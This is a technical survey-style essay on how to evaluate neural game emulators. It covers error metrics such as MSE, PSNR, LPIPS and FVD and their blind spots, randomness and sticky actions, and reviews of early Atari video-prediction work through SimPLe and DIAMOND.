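Suppose each step adds a new error of 0.1 pixel. If $L = 1$, old errors persist without growing, and the ball is at most 10 pixels off after 100 steps. If $L = 1.1$, the bound after $n$ steps is $1.1^n - 1$ pixels, which exceeds the screen's 160-pixel width after 54 steps, less than a second of play. If $L = 0.9$, old errors shrink and the total never exceeds 1 pixel.

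Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version of this limit that also covers random environments. In their proof, they consider running the emulator for one step from the true state. The result differs from the true next state by at most $\varepsilon$, because both start from the same state. It differs from the ordinary rollout by at most $L e_t$, because both follow the emulator's rule from states $e_t$ apart. Adding the two distances gives the limit. The argument also works with the game's rule in place of the emulator's, so $L$ can be the smaller of the two rules' constants.

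A deterministic linear model can reach the limit exactly, but in other cases the limit may be far too pessimistic. If the predicted speed of a ball in free flight is wrong by 0.1 pixel per step, its position error grows by 0.1 pixel at every step. But when position and speed errors are combined as the square root of the sum of their squares, a single step can multiply the combined error by up to 1.62. The formula therefore allows exponential growth, even though the actual error grows only linearly.

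Collisions cause the opposite problem. If the predicted ball is one pixel too low, it may miss a paddle that the real ball hits, and from then on the two balls travel in opposite directions. A rollout can stay accurate for dozens of steps and then fail suddenly, while the average over many recordings changes only gradually. Reporting how many steps each rollout lasts before the ball is more than, say, five pixels off would show these sudden failures.

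Emulators can stay accurate over long rollouts. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Cloning Deterministic Worlds*, trained emulators of mazes with fixed maps and measured the error over 63 steps. A standard emulator went wrong quickly. An emulator with the same architecture kept its error close to zero when it worked from the player's true position and direction instead of a code learned from images. Xia and colleagues conclude that the learned code was the main weakness. In much longer rollouts, the standard emulator got stuck showing walls of a single colour, which they think happened because it was jumping between distant parts of the maze that looked alike.

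Another option is to train a model to predict the state several steps ahead directly, which avoids feeding predictions back in. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) found that such a model made smaller errors than a one-step model in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft.

### Four common scores

The choice of $d$ in the error curve matters as much as the procedure. Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between corresponding pixels. If each of the $N$ pixels has a brightness $x_p$ from 0 to 1, and the predicted brightness is $\hat{x}_p$, then

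$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N}(x_p - \hat{x}_p)^2$$

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the same number on a logarithmic scale, measured in decibels (dB):

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\text{MSE}}$$

A higher PSNR is better, and each additional 10 dB means a tenfold reduction in squared error. For a single frame, PSNR adds no information to MSE, but the score for several frames depends on whether you average before or after converting MSE to PSNR. If one frame has an MSE of 0.0001 (40 dB) and another has 0.01 (20 dB), the average PSNR is 30 dB, but converting the average MSE gives 23 dB. *Inertial Video World Models* averages the PSNR of individual frames. It also adds $10^{-8}$ to every MSE, so a perfect frame scores 80 dB instead of infinity.

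Neither score accounts for where the errors are. *Proximally Sensitive Error for Anomaly Detection and Feature Learning* (2022) criticises MSE for this, since errors concentrated in one region often mean a whole object is wrong, while scattered errors are more likely to be noise.

Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) passes both images through a neural network trained on other images and measures the difference between the features it computes, so lower is better. *GibbsLens* (2026) describes the score as calibrated to human perceptual judgments, and *Stream4D* (2026) notes that it is less sensitive than pixel errors to small misalignments. This tolerance is usually an advantage, but in Pong a small misalignment can decide whether the paddle hits the ball. The score also depends on which network computes the features. *GibbsLens* uses AlexNet and *Inertial Video World Models*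 uses VGG, so their LPIPS figures aren't comparable.

Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) compares a set of generated videos with a set of real ones. A network trained to recognise human activities turns each video into a list of features. FVD then treats each set of features as a normal distribution, with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and measures the distance between the real distribution $r$ and the generated one $g$:

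$$\text{FVD} = \lVert\mu_r - \mu_g\rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

A lower FVD is better, but FVD never compares a video with the particular game it should match. An emulator that produced perfect videos but gave each one to the wrong sequence of actions would get the same FVD as one that matched them correctly. A survey, *World Models* (2026), adds that FVD gives more weight to the quality of individual frames than to consistency over time, and that small samples produce a score above zero even if the two distributions are identical. Published figures may also not measure the same thing. *WorldPack* (2025) points out that the public code for one benchmark calculates FVD for each pair of videos and averages the results, although FVD was defined for whole sets of videos.

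### The missing ball

In Pong, these scores can favour an emulator that fails to draw the ball, the object that matters most. Suppose the ball is 2 pixels wide and 4 high, so it covers 8 of the screen's 33,600 pixels, and its brightness differs from the background's by 0.6. The table below compares four faulty frames that are otherwise perfect.

| Predicted frame | Wrong pixels | MSE | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
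| No ball | 8, each by 0.6 | 0.000086 | 40.7 dB |
| Ball well away from its true position | 16, each by 0.6 | 0.000171 | 37.7 dB |
| Ball one pixel too far left | 8, each by 0.6 | 0.000086 | 40.7 dB |
| Ball correct, whole screen slightly too bright | 33,600, each by 0.01 | 0.000100 | 40.0 dB |

Drawing the ball gives a lower error than leaving it out only if the drawn ball overlaps more than half of the real one, because a misplaced ball adds error both where it should be and where it is drawn. Once the two balls no longer overlap, the error stops growing, so a ball drawn 3 pixels from its correct position scores the same as one drawn 100 pixels away. A change in brightness that few people would notice adds more error than losing the ball.

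If only the ball has moved, and it no longer overlaps its old position, copying the last frame gives a PSNR of 37.7 dB. An emulator that deletes the ball would beat this baseline, because its frame is wrong only at the ball's new position, while the copied frame is wrong at both the old and new positions. In *Momentum* (2026), by contrast, a frozen frame had the best PSNR and LPIPS of all the methods compared. The cameras were stationary and most of the picture never changed, so models scored better on both metrics by generating no motion.

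Networks are often trained on squared error, so they can learn to leave out small objects. Kipf and colleagues give the example of an Atari game in which a bullet is tiny but determines what happens next.

### Scores that count the ball

The most direct remedy is to locate the ball in both frames and measure the distance between the two positions. For the true frame, the position can come from the console's memory, which *OCAtari* (2023) reads to find the objects in Atari games. The paper warns that memory sometimes contains objects that aren't visible on the screen, and the score shouldn't penalize an emulator for leaving those out. For the predicted frame, a program has to find the ball in the image, so the experimenter should first check that the program works on true frames. The experimenter should also count missing balls separately, because if frames without a ball are skipped, an emulator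 that deletes the ball whenever its path is hard to predict will look very accurate.

Games with several identical objects, such as Space Invaders, require a way to pair predicted objects with real ones. *Unsupervised Object-Based Transition Models for 3D Partially Observable Environments* (2021) describes a method that chooses the pairing with the smallest total difference. Overlap between predicted and true objects is a less reliable measure over short periods. *Momentum* notes that a moving object still overlaps most of its previous position one step later, so a prediction that just repeats the previous frame gets credit.

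Another remedy is to calculate the squared error only over the region that matters, as Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) do when training their emulators in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*. In the example above, the MSE over the ball's 8 pixels is 0.36 if the ball is missing, so the background no longer hides the fault. But the MSE is also 0.36 if the emulator draws the ball anywhere outside those pixels, so distinguishing a near miss from a distant one requires a position error.

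A ranking test compares the true next state with several alternatives and checks which one the model assigns the highest probability, or which is closest to its prediction. One common score is the percentage of trials in which the true state comes first. Another is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which averages 1 divided by the true state's rank across trials. A model that ranks the true state first half the time and fourth the other half has an MRR of (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625. The difficulty depends on the alternatives. Almost any model can reject a frame from a different level, but a model must have learned some of the rules to reject a frame in which the ball has passed straight through the paddle.

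*One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) uses both ranking and closeness to compare models of Crafter-OO, a survival game in which a model receives a structured list of facts, such as the player's position and possessions, instead of a picture. It measures closeness by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the predicted state into the true one. For the ranking test, it mixes the true next state with illegal ones, such as a state in which the player has made a stone pickaxe without the necessary materials. Each trial has 7 to 11 candidates.

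| Model | True state ranked first | MRR | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.5% | 0.322 | 121.5 |
| Rules weighted by an earlier method, PoE-World | 10.8% | 0.351 | 10.6 |
| Rules without learned weights | 13.0% | 0.429 | 8.5 |
| Rules weighted by the new method, OneLife | 18.7% | 0.479 | 8.8 |

The PoE-World method cut the edit distance more than tenfold compared with the random model, but ranked the true state first only slightly more often. Khan and colleagues explain that a model quickly accumulates a large edit distance if it changes facts that should stay the same. Most of the improvement may therefore come from leaving those facts unchanged. A baseline that copied the current state would have tested this, but the main comparison doesn't include one. The order of the last two rows also depends on which score is used. OneLife ranks best, but it puts the true state first less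 than a fifth of the time.

Ranking is also limited because, as Maheshwari notes, an emulator has to generate the right future, which is harder than picking it from a list.

### When the future is random

All the scores that compare a prediction with one true frame run into trouble if the game involves chance. Suppose a fish enters the screen from the left or the right with equal probability, and nothing beforehand shows which. Each pixel of the fish differs from the background by $b$. If the emulator predicts a difference of $q$ at one of the left-hand pixels, its expected squared error there is

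$$\tfrac{1}{2}(b - q)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}q^2$$

This is lowest when $q = b/2$, and the same is true on the right. The frame with the lowest expected squared error therefore shows a half-bright fish on each side, which never appears on a real screen.

For a fish of $n$ pixels, the total squared error of this frame is always $nb^2/2$. An emulator that draws one complete fish on a randomly chosen side has no error half the time and an error of $2nb^2$ the other half. Its average error is $nb^2$, twice as high, even though it behaves exactly like a second copy of the game.

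Using PSNR can reverse the result. Suppose the fish has 100 pixels, $b$ is 0.6 and the rest of the frame is perfect. The half-bright frame always scores 32.7 dB. The complete fish scores 26.7 dB on the wrong side and, with the formula in *Inertial Video World Models*, 80 dB on the right one, for an average of 53.3 dB. Averaging the squared errors before converting them to PSNR gives the complete fish 29.7 dB, which is lower than the half-bright frame's score. Which emulator wins therefore depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the conversion, a detail many readers would overlook.

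The half-bright picture is an expected frame, the average of all possible next frames weighted by their probabilities. The complete fish is a sample, one possible frame drawn at random. An expected frame can show where something might be, but it makes a poor input for the next step of a rollout because no training frame looks like it. Andrecki and Taylor add that some planning methods need samples because they have to explore different futures separately.

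The experimenter has to run the emulator many times from the same point and count how often each outcome occurs, because a single recording can't show whether the emulator samples correctly. If the fish enters from the left in 500 of 1,000 runs, give or take about 30, the emulator passes this part of the test.

Log-likelihood avoids the need for samples if the emulator can report probabilities. It is the average logarithm of the probability the emulator gave to each observation that actually occurred:

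$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\log P_M(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

Higher scores are better. An emulator that gives each side a probability of 0.5 scores −0.69 for the fish. One that gives the left 0.9 and the right 0.1 averages −1.20. One that gives the left a probability of 1 scores minus infinity as soon as a fish enters from the right. On average, no emulator can score higher than one that gives the true probabilities.

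Log-likelihood also detects a fault that checking each side separately can easily miss. Suppose an emulator treats the left and right fish as independent, each with probability 0.5. Either side alone looks correct, but a quarter of the emulator's samples contain two fish and another quarter contain none. It gives each of the two real outcomes a probability of only 0.25, so it scores −1.39. Khan and colleagues use log-likelihood to train their model, and the model makes this kind of independence assumption about the facts in its list.

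However, log-likelihood can penalize a near miss as much as a complete failure. Asadi and colleagues illustrate this with an environment that randomly adds or subtracts a fixed amount. For example, if a ball jumps 2 pixels left or right and the emulator makes it jump 3, the emulator gives the true positions zero probability. Its log-likelihood is then minus infinity, and the total variation distance is 1, the maximum. An emulator that made the ball jump 50 pixels would get the same scores. Asadi and colleagues prefer the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the predicted outcomes must move to match the true ones, which is 1 pixel for the 3-pixel jump.

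Chance events can also hide good predictions. Scardecchia and Yang built an environment with 102 numbers of roughly equal variance, of which 2 follow a predictable rule and 100 change at random at every step. A perfect model of the rule would reduce the squared error by only about 2 per cent compared with always predicting the average, because the other 98 per cent comes from the random numbers, which no model can predict.

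### Sticky actions

An experimenter can use sticky actions to add a known amount of randomness to an Atari game. At the default setting, each step has a 25 per cent chance that the environment repeats the last action it carried out instead of the player's new one. If a player switches to a new action and keeps choosing it, the change takes effect immediately 75 per cent of the time, one step late about 19 per cent of the time and two steps late about 5 per cent of the time.

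Machado and colleagues tested the effect of sticky actions on the Brute, an agent that stores the histories it has visited and repeats the best one. In the game Asterix, its average score fell from 6,909 without sticky actions to 308 with them. The score of DQN, a neural network that chooses its actions from the screen, fell only from 3,501 to 3,123. An emulator that had memorised whole games would have a similar problem, because small delays would soon lead to situations it had not memorised.

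The right test depends on what the recordings contain. If they list the actions the environment carried out, the game is still deterministic, so there is one correct frame at each step. If they list only the player's choices, the emulator has to predict the right probabilities for the next frame. Suppose the paddle is still and the player tells it to move up. The frame with the lowest expected squared error shows the paddle's top edge at 75 per cent brightness in its new position and its bottom edge at 25 per cent in the old one. The last action carried out also becomes part of the hidden state, which the emulator may have to infer from how the paddle moved.

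### Andrecki and Taylor's experiment

Andrecki and Taylor tested how well a network could predict a random environment for which they could calculate nearly optimal predictions. They simulated one or more balls moving at almost constant velocity, with some random noise. In some versions the balls bounced off the walls and one another, and in others they passed through. The network received only 28-by-28-pixel images and took no actions.

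Their network was recurrent, like that of Chiappa and colleagues, and had a memory of 256 numbers. During training they replaced 30 per cent of the input images with blanks, and later increased this to 98 per cent. The network still had to predict the missing images, so it had to learn to carry information forward in its memory.

In the main test, the network received eight true images followed only by blanks, and the experimenters measured the squared error of its predictions over 160 steps. They compared the network with a particle filter, a standard method for tracking something uncertain. The filter keeps many guesses, called particles, about where every ball is and how fast it is moving. At each step it moves all the particles by the simulation's rules, including the random noise. When a new measurement arrives, the filter copies the particles that fit it and discards those that don't.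 Without new measurements, the particles gradually spread out.

The filter had considerable advantages because Andrecki and Taylor gave it the exact rules of the simulation and the balls' positions as numbers, so it didn't have to find them in images. They expected it to be close to the best possible predictor with 1,000 particles. They averaged the images that the particles implied to get an expected image, which they could compare directly with the network's output. Squared error is a reasonable score here because both methods produced expected images, and the true expected image has the lowest squared error on average.

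The comparison also included an uninformed baseline, which always predicted the average image. The particle filter's error is roughly the unavoidable error, and the baseline's is the error of a predictor that knows nothing about where the balls are now.

The network's images resembled the filter's but were blurrier. Its error rose gradually after the true images stopped, and neither method did worse than the uninformed baseline. The filter was more accurate throughout, particularly when balls collided, since a small error before a collision becomes a large one afterwards. Collisions were also harder to learn, with two colliding balls taking about ten times as many training updates as a single ball.

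Andrecki and Taylor then trained an additional part of the network to produce samples. They trained it to make images that a second network couldn't tell from real ones, and to make the average of many samples match the expected image. The second goal was meant to stop the network from producing the same plausible image every time. The samples were sharp and looked realistic, but when the network was most uncertain, they didn't seem to cover all the places the balls could be.

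The experiment supports the claim that a network can learn hidden quantities from images alone, because predicting where a ball will be long after the last image requires an estimate of its velocity. It doesn't test whether a network can predict the effects of actions. For an Atari game with sticky actions, an experimenter could build a similar reference without a particle filter by returning to a saved moment, playing the same chosen actions 1,000 times with fresh random delays, and averaging the resulting frames.

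## How well early neural emulators predicted Atari games

Most of the evidence for Andrecki and Taylor's claim about Atari comes from two papers. In *Action-Conditional Video Prediction using Deep Networks in Atari Games* (2015), Junhyuk Oh, Xiaoxiao Guo and colleagues trained networks to predict the screens of five games from past frames and the player's actions. As far as they knew, they were the first to make and evaluate long-term predictions of such large images in response to actions. Chiappa and colleagues then changed the design, extended the work to ten games and let people play in the resulting emulator.

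### Oh and colleagues' network

The network has three parts. An encoder compresses past frames into 2,048 numbers, an action step changes those numbers according to what the player does, and a decoder expands the result into a full-colour frame. Oh and colleagues built a feedforward version, which receives the last four frames together, and a recurrent version, which receives one frame at a time and carries a memory between them. The recurrent version receives 11 true frames before it starts to predict.

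Write $h$ for the encoder's numbers and $a$ for a list with one entry per action, which is 1 for the chosen action and 0 for the others. The action step multiplies the two to produce new numbers $h'$:

$$h'_i = \sum_{j,l} W_{ijl}\, h_j\, a_l + b_i$$

Only one of the $a_l$ is 1, so each action has its own table of weights for transforming the picture. Appending the action to the encoded picture would be simpler, but in a single layer of this kind, the appended action would add the same amounts to $h'$ whatever the picture shows. In their published reply to the NIPS reviewers, the researchers report that a network with this simpler design failed to distinguish the actions unless it had extra layers.

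A game with 18 actions would need about 75 million weights for the action step alone. Oh and colleagues reduced this to about 8 million by splitting the step into smaller parts:

$$h' = W^{dec}\,(W^{enc} h \odot W^{a} a) + b$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. Each list here has 2,048 entries, called factors. The actions now share most of their weights, which suits a game like Seaquest, where the fish keep swimming whichever way the player steers the submarine.

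After training on Seaquest, Oh and colleagues selected the roughly 40 per cent of factors that varied most from one action to another. When they switched off the other factors, the network drew a sharp, moving submarine against an average background. When they switched off the selected factors, the fish moved but the submarine stayed still. The network had learned, without labels, to separate what the player controls from everything else.

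### Training on one, three and five steps

For training data, Oh and colleagues recorded the game-playing agent DQN, with 30 per cent of its actions replaced by random ones. They collected about 500,000 training frames per game and another 50,000 for testing. DQN chooses an action once every four frames, so they kept only 15 frames per second. The training frames for each game therefore cover about nine hours of play, and a 100-step rollout covers a little under seven seconds.

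Each network trained in three phases. In the first, it predicted one step ahead from true frames. In the next two, it predicted three and then five steps ahead, using its own predictions as input, and training reduced the average squared error over all the steps. This taught the network to cope with its own small mistakes. According to the reply to reviewers, networks that started with five-step predictions did much worse, especially the recurrent ones.

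### Convincing videos and small mistakes

Oh and colleagues judged the predicted videos reasonable for 30 to 500 steps, depending on the game, or 2 to 33 seconds of play. In one rollout of Freeway, a game about getting a chicken across a busy road, the chicken reached the top of the screen after more than 250 steps, and both versions of the network predicted that it would reappear at the bottom.

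They also trained two simpler networks for comparison. One received only the last frame and the action, and its predictions quickly became inaccurate. The other was the feedforward network without the action input. It predicted the traffic in Freeway but not the chicken, and in Seaquest the player's submarine vanished from its predicted frames within a few steps.

The full networks predicted small objects poorly, such as the bullets in Space Invaders, which Oh and colleagues attributed to the use of squared error in training. In Seaquest, the networks predicted new fish and divers with realistic shapes and movements, but these often didn't match the ones in the real game. Oh and colleagues explained that new objects seemed to enter from the left or right at random. One of the NIPS reviewers wasn't sure that the arrivals were truly random, which was a reasonable doubt because the games themselves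 are deterministic.

In one rollout of Ms. Pac-Man, the recurrent version placed the player's figure one or two pixels from its true position by the fourth frame. The real figure had reached a crossroads, but the predicted figure was still in the corridor before it. When the player pressed up, the real figure turned, while the predicted figure had a wall above it and kept moving right. After a few steps the two screens were entirely different. The feedforward version was less prone to this mistake, probably because its filters compare several frames directly and so measure movement more precisely.

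The recurrent version predicted Space Invaders better than the feedforward version. The invaders all move at once about every nine steps and stand still in between. The feedforward version received only the last four frames, which can look the same whether the next move is one step away or five, so it couldn't predict when the invaders would move.

### Replacing the screen that DQN sees

Over 100 steps, both versions had lower squared errors than the two simpler networks in all five games, though the network without actions came fairly close in every game except Seaquest. It couldn't predict where the player's figure would go, but that figure covers only a small part of the screen.

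Oh and colleagues therefore also tested whether the predictions were good enough to play by. They took a DQN agent that had learned on real frames and gave it only predicted ones. DQN chose each action from the last four predicted frames, and the network then predicted the next frame. Every $n$ steps, with $n$ ranging from 1 to 100, they restarted the network from the true frames. The real game had to run alongside to supply those frames, and presumably the score too, since the network didn't predict rewards. They averaged each result over 30 games.

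DQN scored lower when it played from predicted frames instead of real ones. When the network predicted only a few steps between restarts, DQN scored almost as well as it did with the real screen. With 100 steps between restarts, it still scored much better than random play in three of the five games.

This test separated the networks far more clearly than squared error did. If the submarine DQN controls is missing from the predicted frame or in the wrong place, DQN chooses actions for a situation that doesn't exist in the real game, however accurately the network predicted the fish. The submarine covers only a few of the frame's thousands of pixels, so getting it wrong adds little to the squared error, but the game score depends on it at almost every step.

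One reviewer noted that the scores are harder to interpret as a measure of the emulator itself. An error that a person would notice at once might not affect how DQN plays, and slightly blurred frames might make it play badly even if every object is in the right place. The reviewer would have preferred a network that also predicted rewards, so that an agent could plan with it.

Oh and colleagues used the predictions to look ahead in a simple way. While learning, DQN occasionally tries a random action. In their version, the network instead predicted the next frame for every possible action, and DQN tried the action whose frame looked least like recent ones. They repeated the experiment with the real Atari software supplying the next frames, which allows a direct comparison between the network and the original game. The table shows the average scores after training.

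| Game | Random exploration | Guided by the network | Guided by the real game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 13,119 | 13,265 | 13,002 |
| Space Invaders | 698 | 681 | 708 |
| Freeway | 30.9 | 32.2 | 32.2 |
| Qbert | 3,876 | 8,238 | 7,969 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,281 | 2,522 | 2,702 |

The network worked about as well as the real game in every case. Each difference between the last two columns is less than twice its statistical uncertainty, counting only the variation between games played after training. This is good evidence that the network could replace the real game for this purpose, but it only had to predict one step ahead from true frames.

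### Chiappa and colleagues' changes

Chiappa and colleagues kept the five games and added Bowling, Breakout, Fishing Derby, Pong and River Raid. They chose the new games for their difficulties, such as the scrolling landscape in River Raid, the thin lines in Fishing Derby and the tiny ball in Pong and Breakout.

Chiappa and colleagues also collected ten times as much data, five million training frames per game, or about 93 hours of play by DQN, after finding that one million was too few. A network trained on one million frames of Ms. Pac-Man predicted exactly when the ghosts would stop fleeing and start chasing again, although its input frames didn't contain enough information to work this out. They concluded that the network had memorised the sequence.

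Their main change to the design concerned where the action enters the network. In the recurrent version of Oh and colleagues' network, the action affects only the predicted frame:

$$m_t = f(m_{t-1}, C(o_{t-1})), \qquad \hat{o}_t = D(m_t, a_{t-1})$$

The memory $m_t$ registers an action only through its visible effects in the next frame. If a button press has no visible effect until several frames later, the network has no record of the press when it predicts those frames. Chiappa and colleagues therefore fed the action into the memory update $f$ instead of the decoder $D$.

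In a direct comparison, the older arrangement generally did worse in the games that were hardest to predict. It drew the fish in Seaquest poorly and was worse at updating the score.

After the warm-up, a third arrangement updated its memory from the actions alone, without using frames. This saves a lot of computation if only the final frame of a long sequence is needed. Its long-term predictions were usually worse, though it did better in some of the difficult games. In Fishing Derby it tended to add small fish that weren't in the real game.

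### Accuracy against sharpness

Oh and colleagues had trained mainly on true frames and later on the network's own predictions. Chiappa and colleagues tested whether this was the best mixture. In their main comparison, each network predicted 15 frames in a row during training, and they varied how many of those predictions started from the frame the network had just predicted instead of the true one. They measured the error over 100 steps, averaged over 10,000 test sequences, and watched videos of 200 steps.

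Networks trained entirely on their own predictions had the lowest long-term errors, but they produced blurrier frames and had higher short-term errors. The table compares the two extremes.

| Game | Trained only on true frames | Trained only on its own predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | Fish soon vanish and no new ones arrive | New fish arrive, often in the right place, but look blurred |
| Pong | Ball often leaves the paddle in the wrong direction | Direction is much more accurate, but the ball vanishes more often when the player hits it |
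| River Raid | No new objects or scenery appear | New objects and scenery appear, mostly in the right place |
| Freeway | Chicken sometimes vanishes | Chicken very rarely vanishes |
| Breakout | Ball often vanishes after hitting the paddle | Paddle is very accurate, but the ball is almost always missing |

Chiappa and colleagues explain the pattern by which errors each kind of training penalizes. When a network always receives true frames, an earlier mistake doesn't affect its later predictions, so training can improve fine detail. When it has to continue from its own frames, sending a ball the wrong way adds to the error at every later step, so it learns the rules of movement first. The number of consecutive predictions matters as well as their overall share. Networks that alternated between true and predicted frames did worse over long periods than networks that made seven predictions in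 a row, though the overall share was the same.

The Seaquest result is also relevant to the reviewer's doubt about randomness. If all new fish arrived at random, changing the network's training shouldn't have helped it place them correctly more often. At least some of the arrivals that looked random in 2015 were therefore predictable from the earlier frames and actions.

Some games remained difficult to predict under every form of training. In Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders, predictions stayed accurate for only a few steps. Ms. Pac-Man's ghosts follow complicated rules that depend on the player's position, and DQN rarely visited some parts of the maze, so the recordings contained little data from those parts.

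### Breakout without a ball

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break rows of bricks. The network trained only on its own predictions followed the paddle closely but almost never drew the ball. This network had the lowest error at long range, even though nobody could play the game without seeing the ball.

As in the Pong example, leaving the ball out adds less squared error than drawing it in the wrong place, and a misplaced ball is hard to avoid in a long rollout. Chiappa and colleagues call this error a misleading guide to the performance they wanted. They discovered the fault by watching the videos. For Breakout, they preferred networks trained on a mixture of true and predicted frames, and they thought enlarging the ball before training would help considerably.

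### People at the controls

DQN, the agent that had produced the training data, also chose the actions in all these tests. Chiappa and colleagues then let people play Pong, Breakout and Freeway inside the networks to test whether the networks could handle a different style of play. They chose these games for their simple controls. They didn't expect a network to predict Bowling accurately if the player walked up and down the alley, because DQN never did.

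One person played Pong for 500 steps, about 33 seconds. The game began at 2–0. The opponent then scored five times and the person twice, and the network updated the score correctly each time. A game of Breakout lasted 350 steps, with accurate movement and scoring.

In Freeway, a game lasted 2,000 steps, or over two minutes. The network predicted the score correctly up to 14 crossings. The score then began to flash, as it does in the real game when time is nearly up, and the network began to get the number wrong. DQN always had more than 20 points by then, so the network had never been trained on a flashing 14. The flashing and the game's restart still came at the right times.

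People could play for longer inside networks trained on a mixture of true and predicted frames than inside those trained only on their own predictions, which were more fragile when the game reached a situation that wasn't in the training data. Yet the networks trained only on their own predictions had lower long-term test errors. Chiappa and colleagues suggest that these networks were at greater risk of fitting DQN's habits too closely. The finding is informal, because they don't report how many people played or how long the games lasted on average, but it shows that tests on held-out recordings can favour an emulator that is worse for human play.

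Chiappa and colleagues also acknowledge that a network sometimes predicted an event from a series of actions that always accompanied it in the recordings, rather than from its real cause. Suppose DQN twitched the paddle just before every hit and at no other time. A network could learn to show a bounce after every twitch. It would predict the bounces in DQN's games correctly, but a person who twitched the paddle when the ball was elsewhere would see a bounce that shouldn't happen.

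### A racing car and a maze

The same method worked in two three-dimensional environments. In the car-racing game TORCS, the network predicted accurate frames for up to several hundred steps, including new scenery and the dashboard dials, and a person could drive in the emulated game for several hundred frames. When the driver released the accelerator, the car slowed slightly but never stopped. The agent that produced the training data had never released the accelerator for more than a few steps at a time.

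The other environment was a set of randomly generated mazes, seen from the point of view of someone walking through them. A network needs memory here because most of the maze is out of sight. When a person turned in a full circle, the network reproduced the same walls instead of generating new ones. The training recordings favoured this skill because the agent alternated between 15 steps of wandering and 15 steps of spinning on the spot. The network predicted nearby walls more reliably than distant ones, and it made long corridors too short. Paintings were rare in the recordings, and a person once walked straight through one on a wall.

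Chiappa and colleagues then used the network to guide an agent exploring the mazes. The agent simulated many random sequences of actions and compared the predicted frames with those it had seen recently. It covered more of the maze than a random explorer when it looked six steps ahead. When it looked much further ahead, its choices were no better than random, because the prediction errors were as large as the differences between the options.

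### How reliable is "reliably"?

Andrecki and Taylor write that Chiappa and colleagues' network reliably predicted observations tens of steps ahead when they introduce their argument about equivalence. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that both Atari experiments produced reliable predictions for up to hundreds of steps, and they call Atari worlds "close to solved".

The more modest description fits Bowling, Freeway and Pong, at least when DQN chooses the actions, but it overstates how well the emulator predicted Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders. Tens of steps is also a short time for a player, since 30 steps at this rate last two seconds.

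The larger figure depends partly on what one counts. Chiappa and colleagues describe their predictions as coherent for hundreds of steps, meaning that objects persist and move sensibly. Coherent predictions can still differ from what the original game would have produced from the same actions. Tests in which people played Pong and Freeway showed that the networks could keep a believable game going, but the researchers report no comparison with frames from the original game under the same actions, which they would have needed to show that the predictions were also correct.

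Neither paper tested whether a judge could tell real screens from predicted ones. Andrecki and Taylor concluded that this would be difficult, which can reasonably be inferred from the videos of the best-predicted games. The conclusion would be wrong for Breakout in the version with the lowest long-term error, because a judge could tell the screens apart just by looking for the ball.

### SimPLe and DIAMOND

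Later researchers used neural emulators to train agents as well as test them. In 2019, Kaiser and colleagues introduced SimPLe (Simulated Policy Learning). An agent plays the real game briefly, a network learns to imitate the game from the recordings, and the agent practises inside the network before returning to the real game to record more play. After 15 rounds, the agent has taken about 100,000 steps in the real game, or two hours of play, and about 15 million in the imitation.

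SimPLe restarts the emulator from a real frame every 50 steps to limit the build-up of errors. Its training also ignores any pixel that is already nearly right, so that large areas of background don't outweigh small objects such as the ball in Pong. In *Simulated Policy Learning in Video Models*, a shorter account of the work, Kaiser and Erhan (2019) say that predictions for Freeway, Pong and Breakout could be nearly pixel-perfect for up to 50 steps.

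Other errors, such as the ball in Pong sometimes splitting in two, did not much affect what the agent learned. But bullets in Atlantis and Battlezone were so small that they tended to disappear.

Agents trained this way reached the maximum score in Pong and Freeway, though not in every run. In some failed runs of Freeway, the agent stopped exploring too early, and Kaiser and colleagues think the emulator then had too little data to learn what happens near the top of the road. The chicken could vanish as it climbed, so the agent could not discover the reward for crossing. The neural emulator took 32 milliseconds per frame, about 80 times as long as the 0.4 milliseconds the ordinary Atari software took.

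DIAMOND, which Alonso, Jelley and colleagues (2024) describe in *Diffusion for World Modeling*, generates each frame by diffusion, a method common in image generators. It starts with random noise and removes it in a few passes, guided by the recent frames and actions. In Breakout, rollouts made with a single pass per frame remained stable for 1,000 steps. In Boxing, where the opponent's next move is hard to predict, one pass produced a blurred average of the possibilities, while several passes produced a sharp image of one of them. Alonso and colleagues chose three passes for all games.

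"Diffusion for World Modeling: Visual Details Matter in Atari" compared DIAMOND with IRIS, an earlier emulator that converts each image into a limited set of symbols. In IRIS's frames of the game Asterix, an enemy turned into a reward and back again, which changes only a few pixels but reverses what the player should do. DIAMOND's frames didn't have this fault, and in Breakout it correctly added seven points for each red brick. DIAMOND's memory is still limited to a fixed window of recent frames.

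Agents trained inside DIAMOND scored an average of 1.46 across 26 games, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player. They beat the human score in 11 of the games, and a few high scores, such as about 7.2 in Boxing, raise the average considerably.

These scores measure the emulator and its agent together. The agent repeatedly returns to the real game, and the emulator continues to learn from the agent's play there, so the final emulator may be accurate only for that agent's way of playing. In newer tests, such as those of Lu and colleagues, researchers freeze the finished emulator and train a new agent inside it.

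## Letting people and agents play inside the emulator

A recording tests an emulator only on the actions that the recorded player took. Suppose an emulator goes visibly wrong after one action, which the player takes once in every 1,000 steps. A clip of 60 frames has about a 6 per cent chance of containing that action. Even a judge who never missed the fault would be right only about 53 per cent of the time when asked whether a clip came from the emulator or the game. A judge who holds the controls can take the action at once, and repeat it if the result looks odd.

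A judge who plays inside the emulator has no recording to compare against. They can rely on their knowledge of the rules, or save their actions and replay them in the original game from the same starting state. If the game is deterministic, replaying the actions gives an exact comparison.

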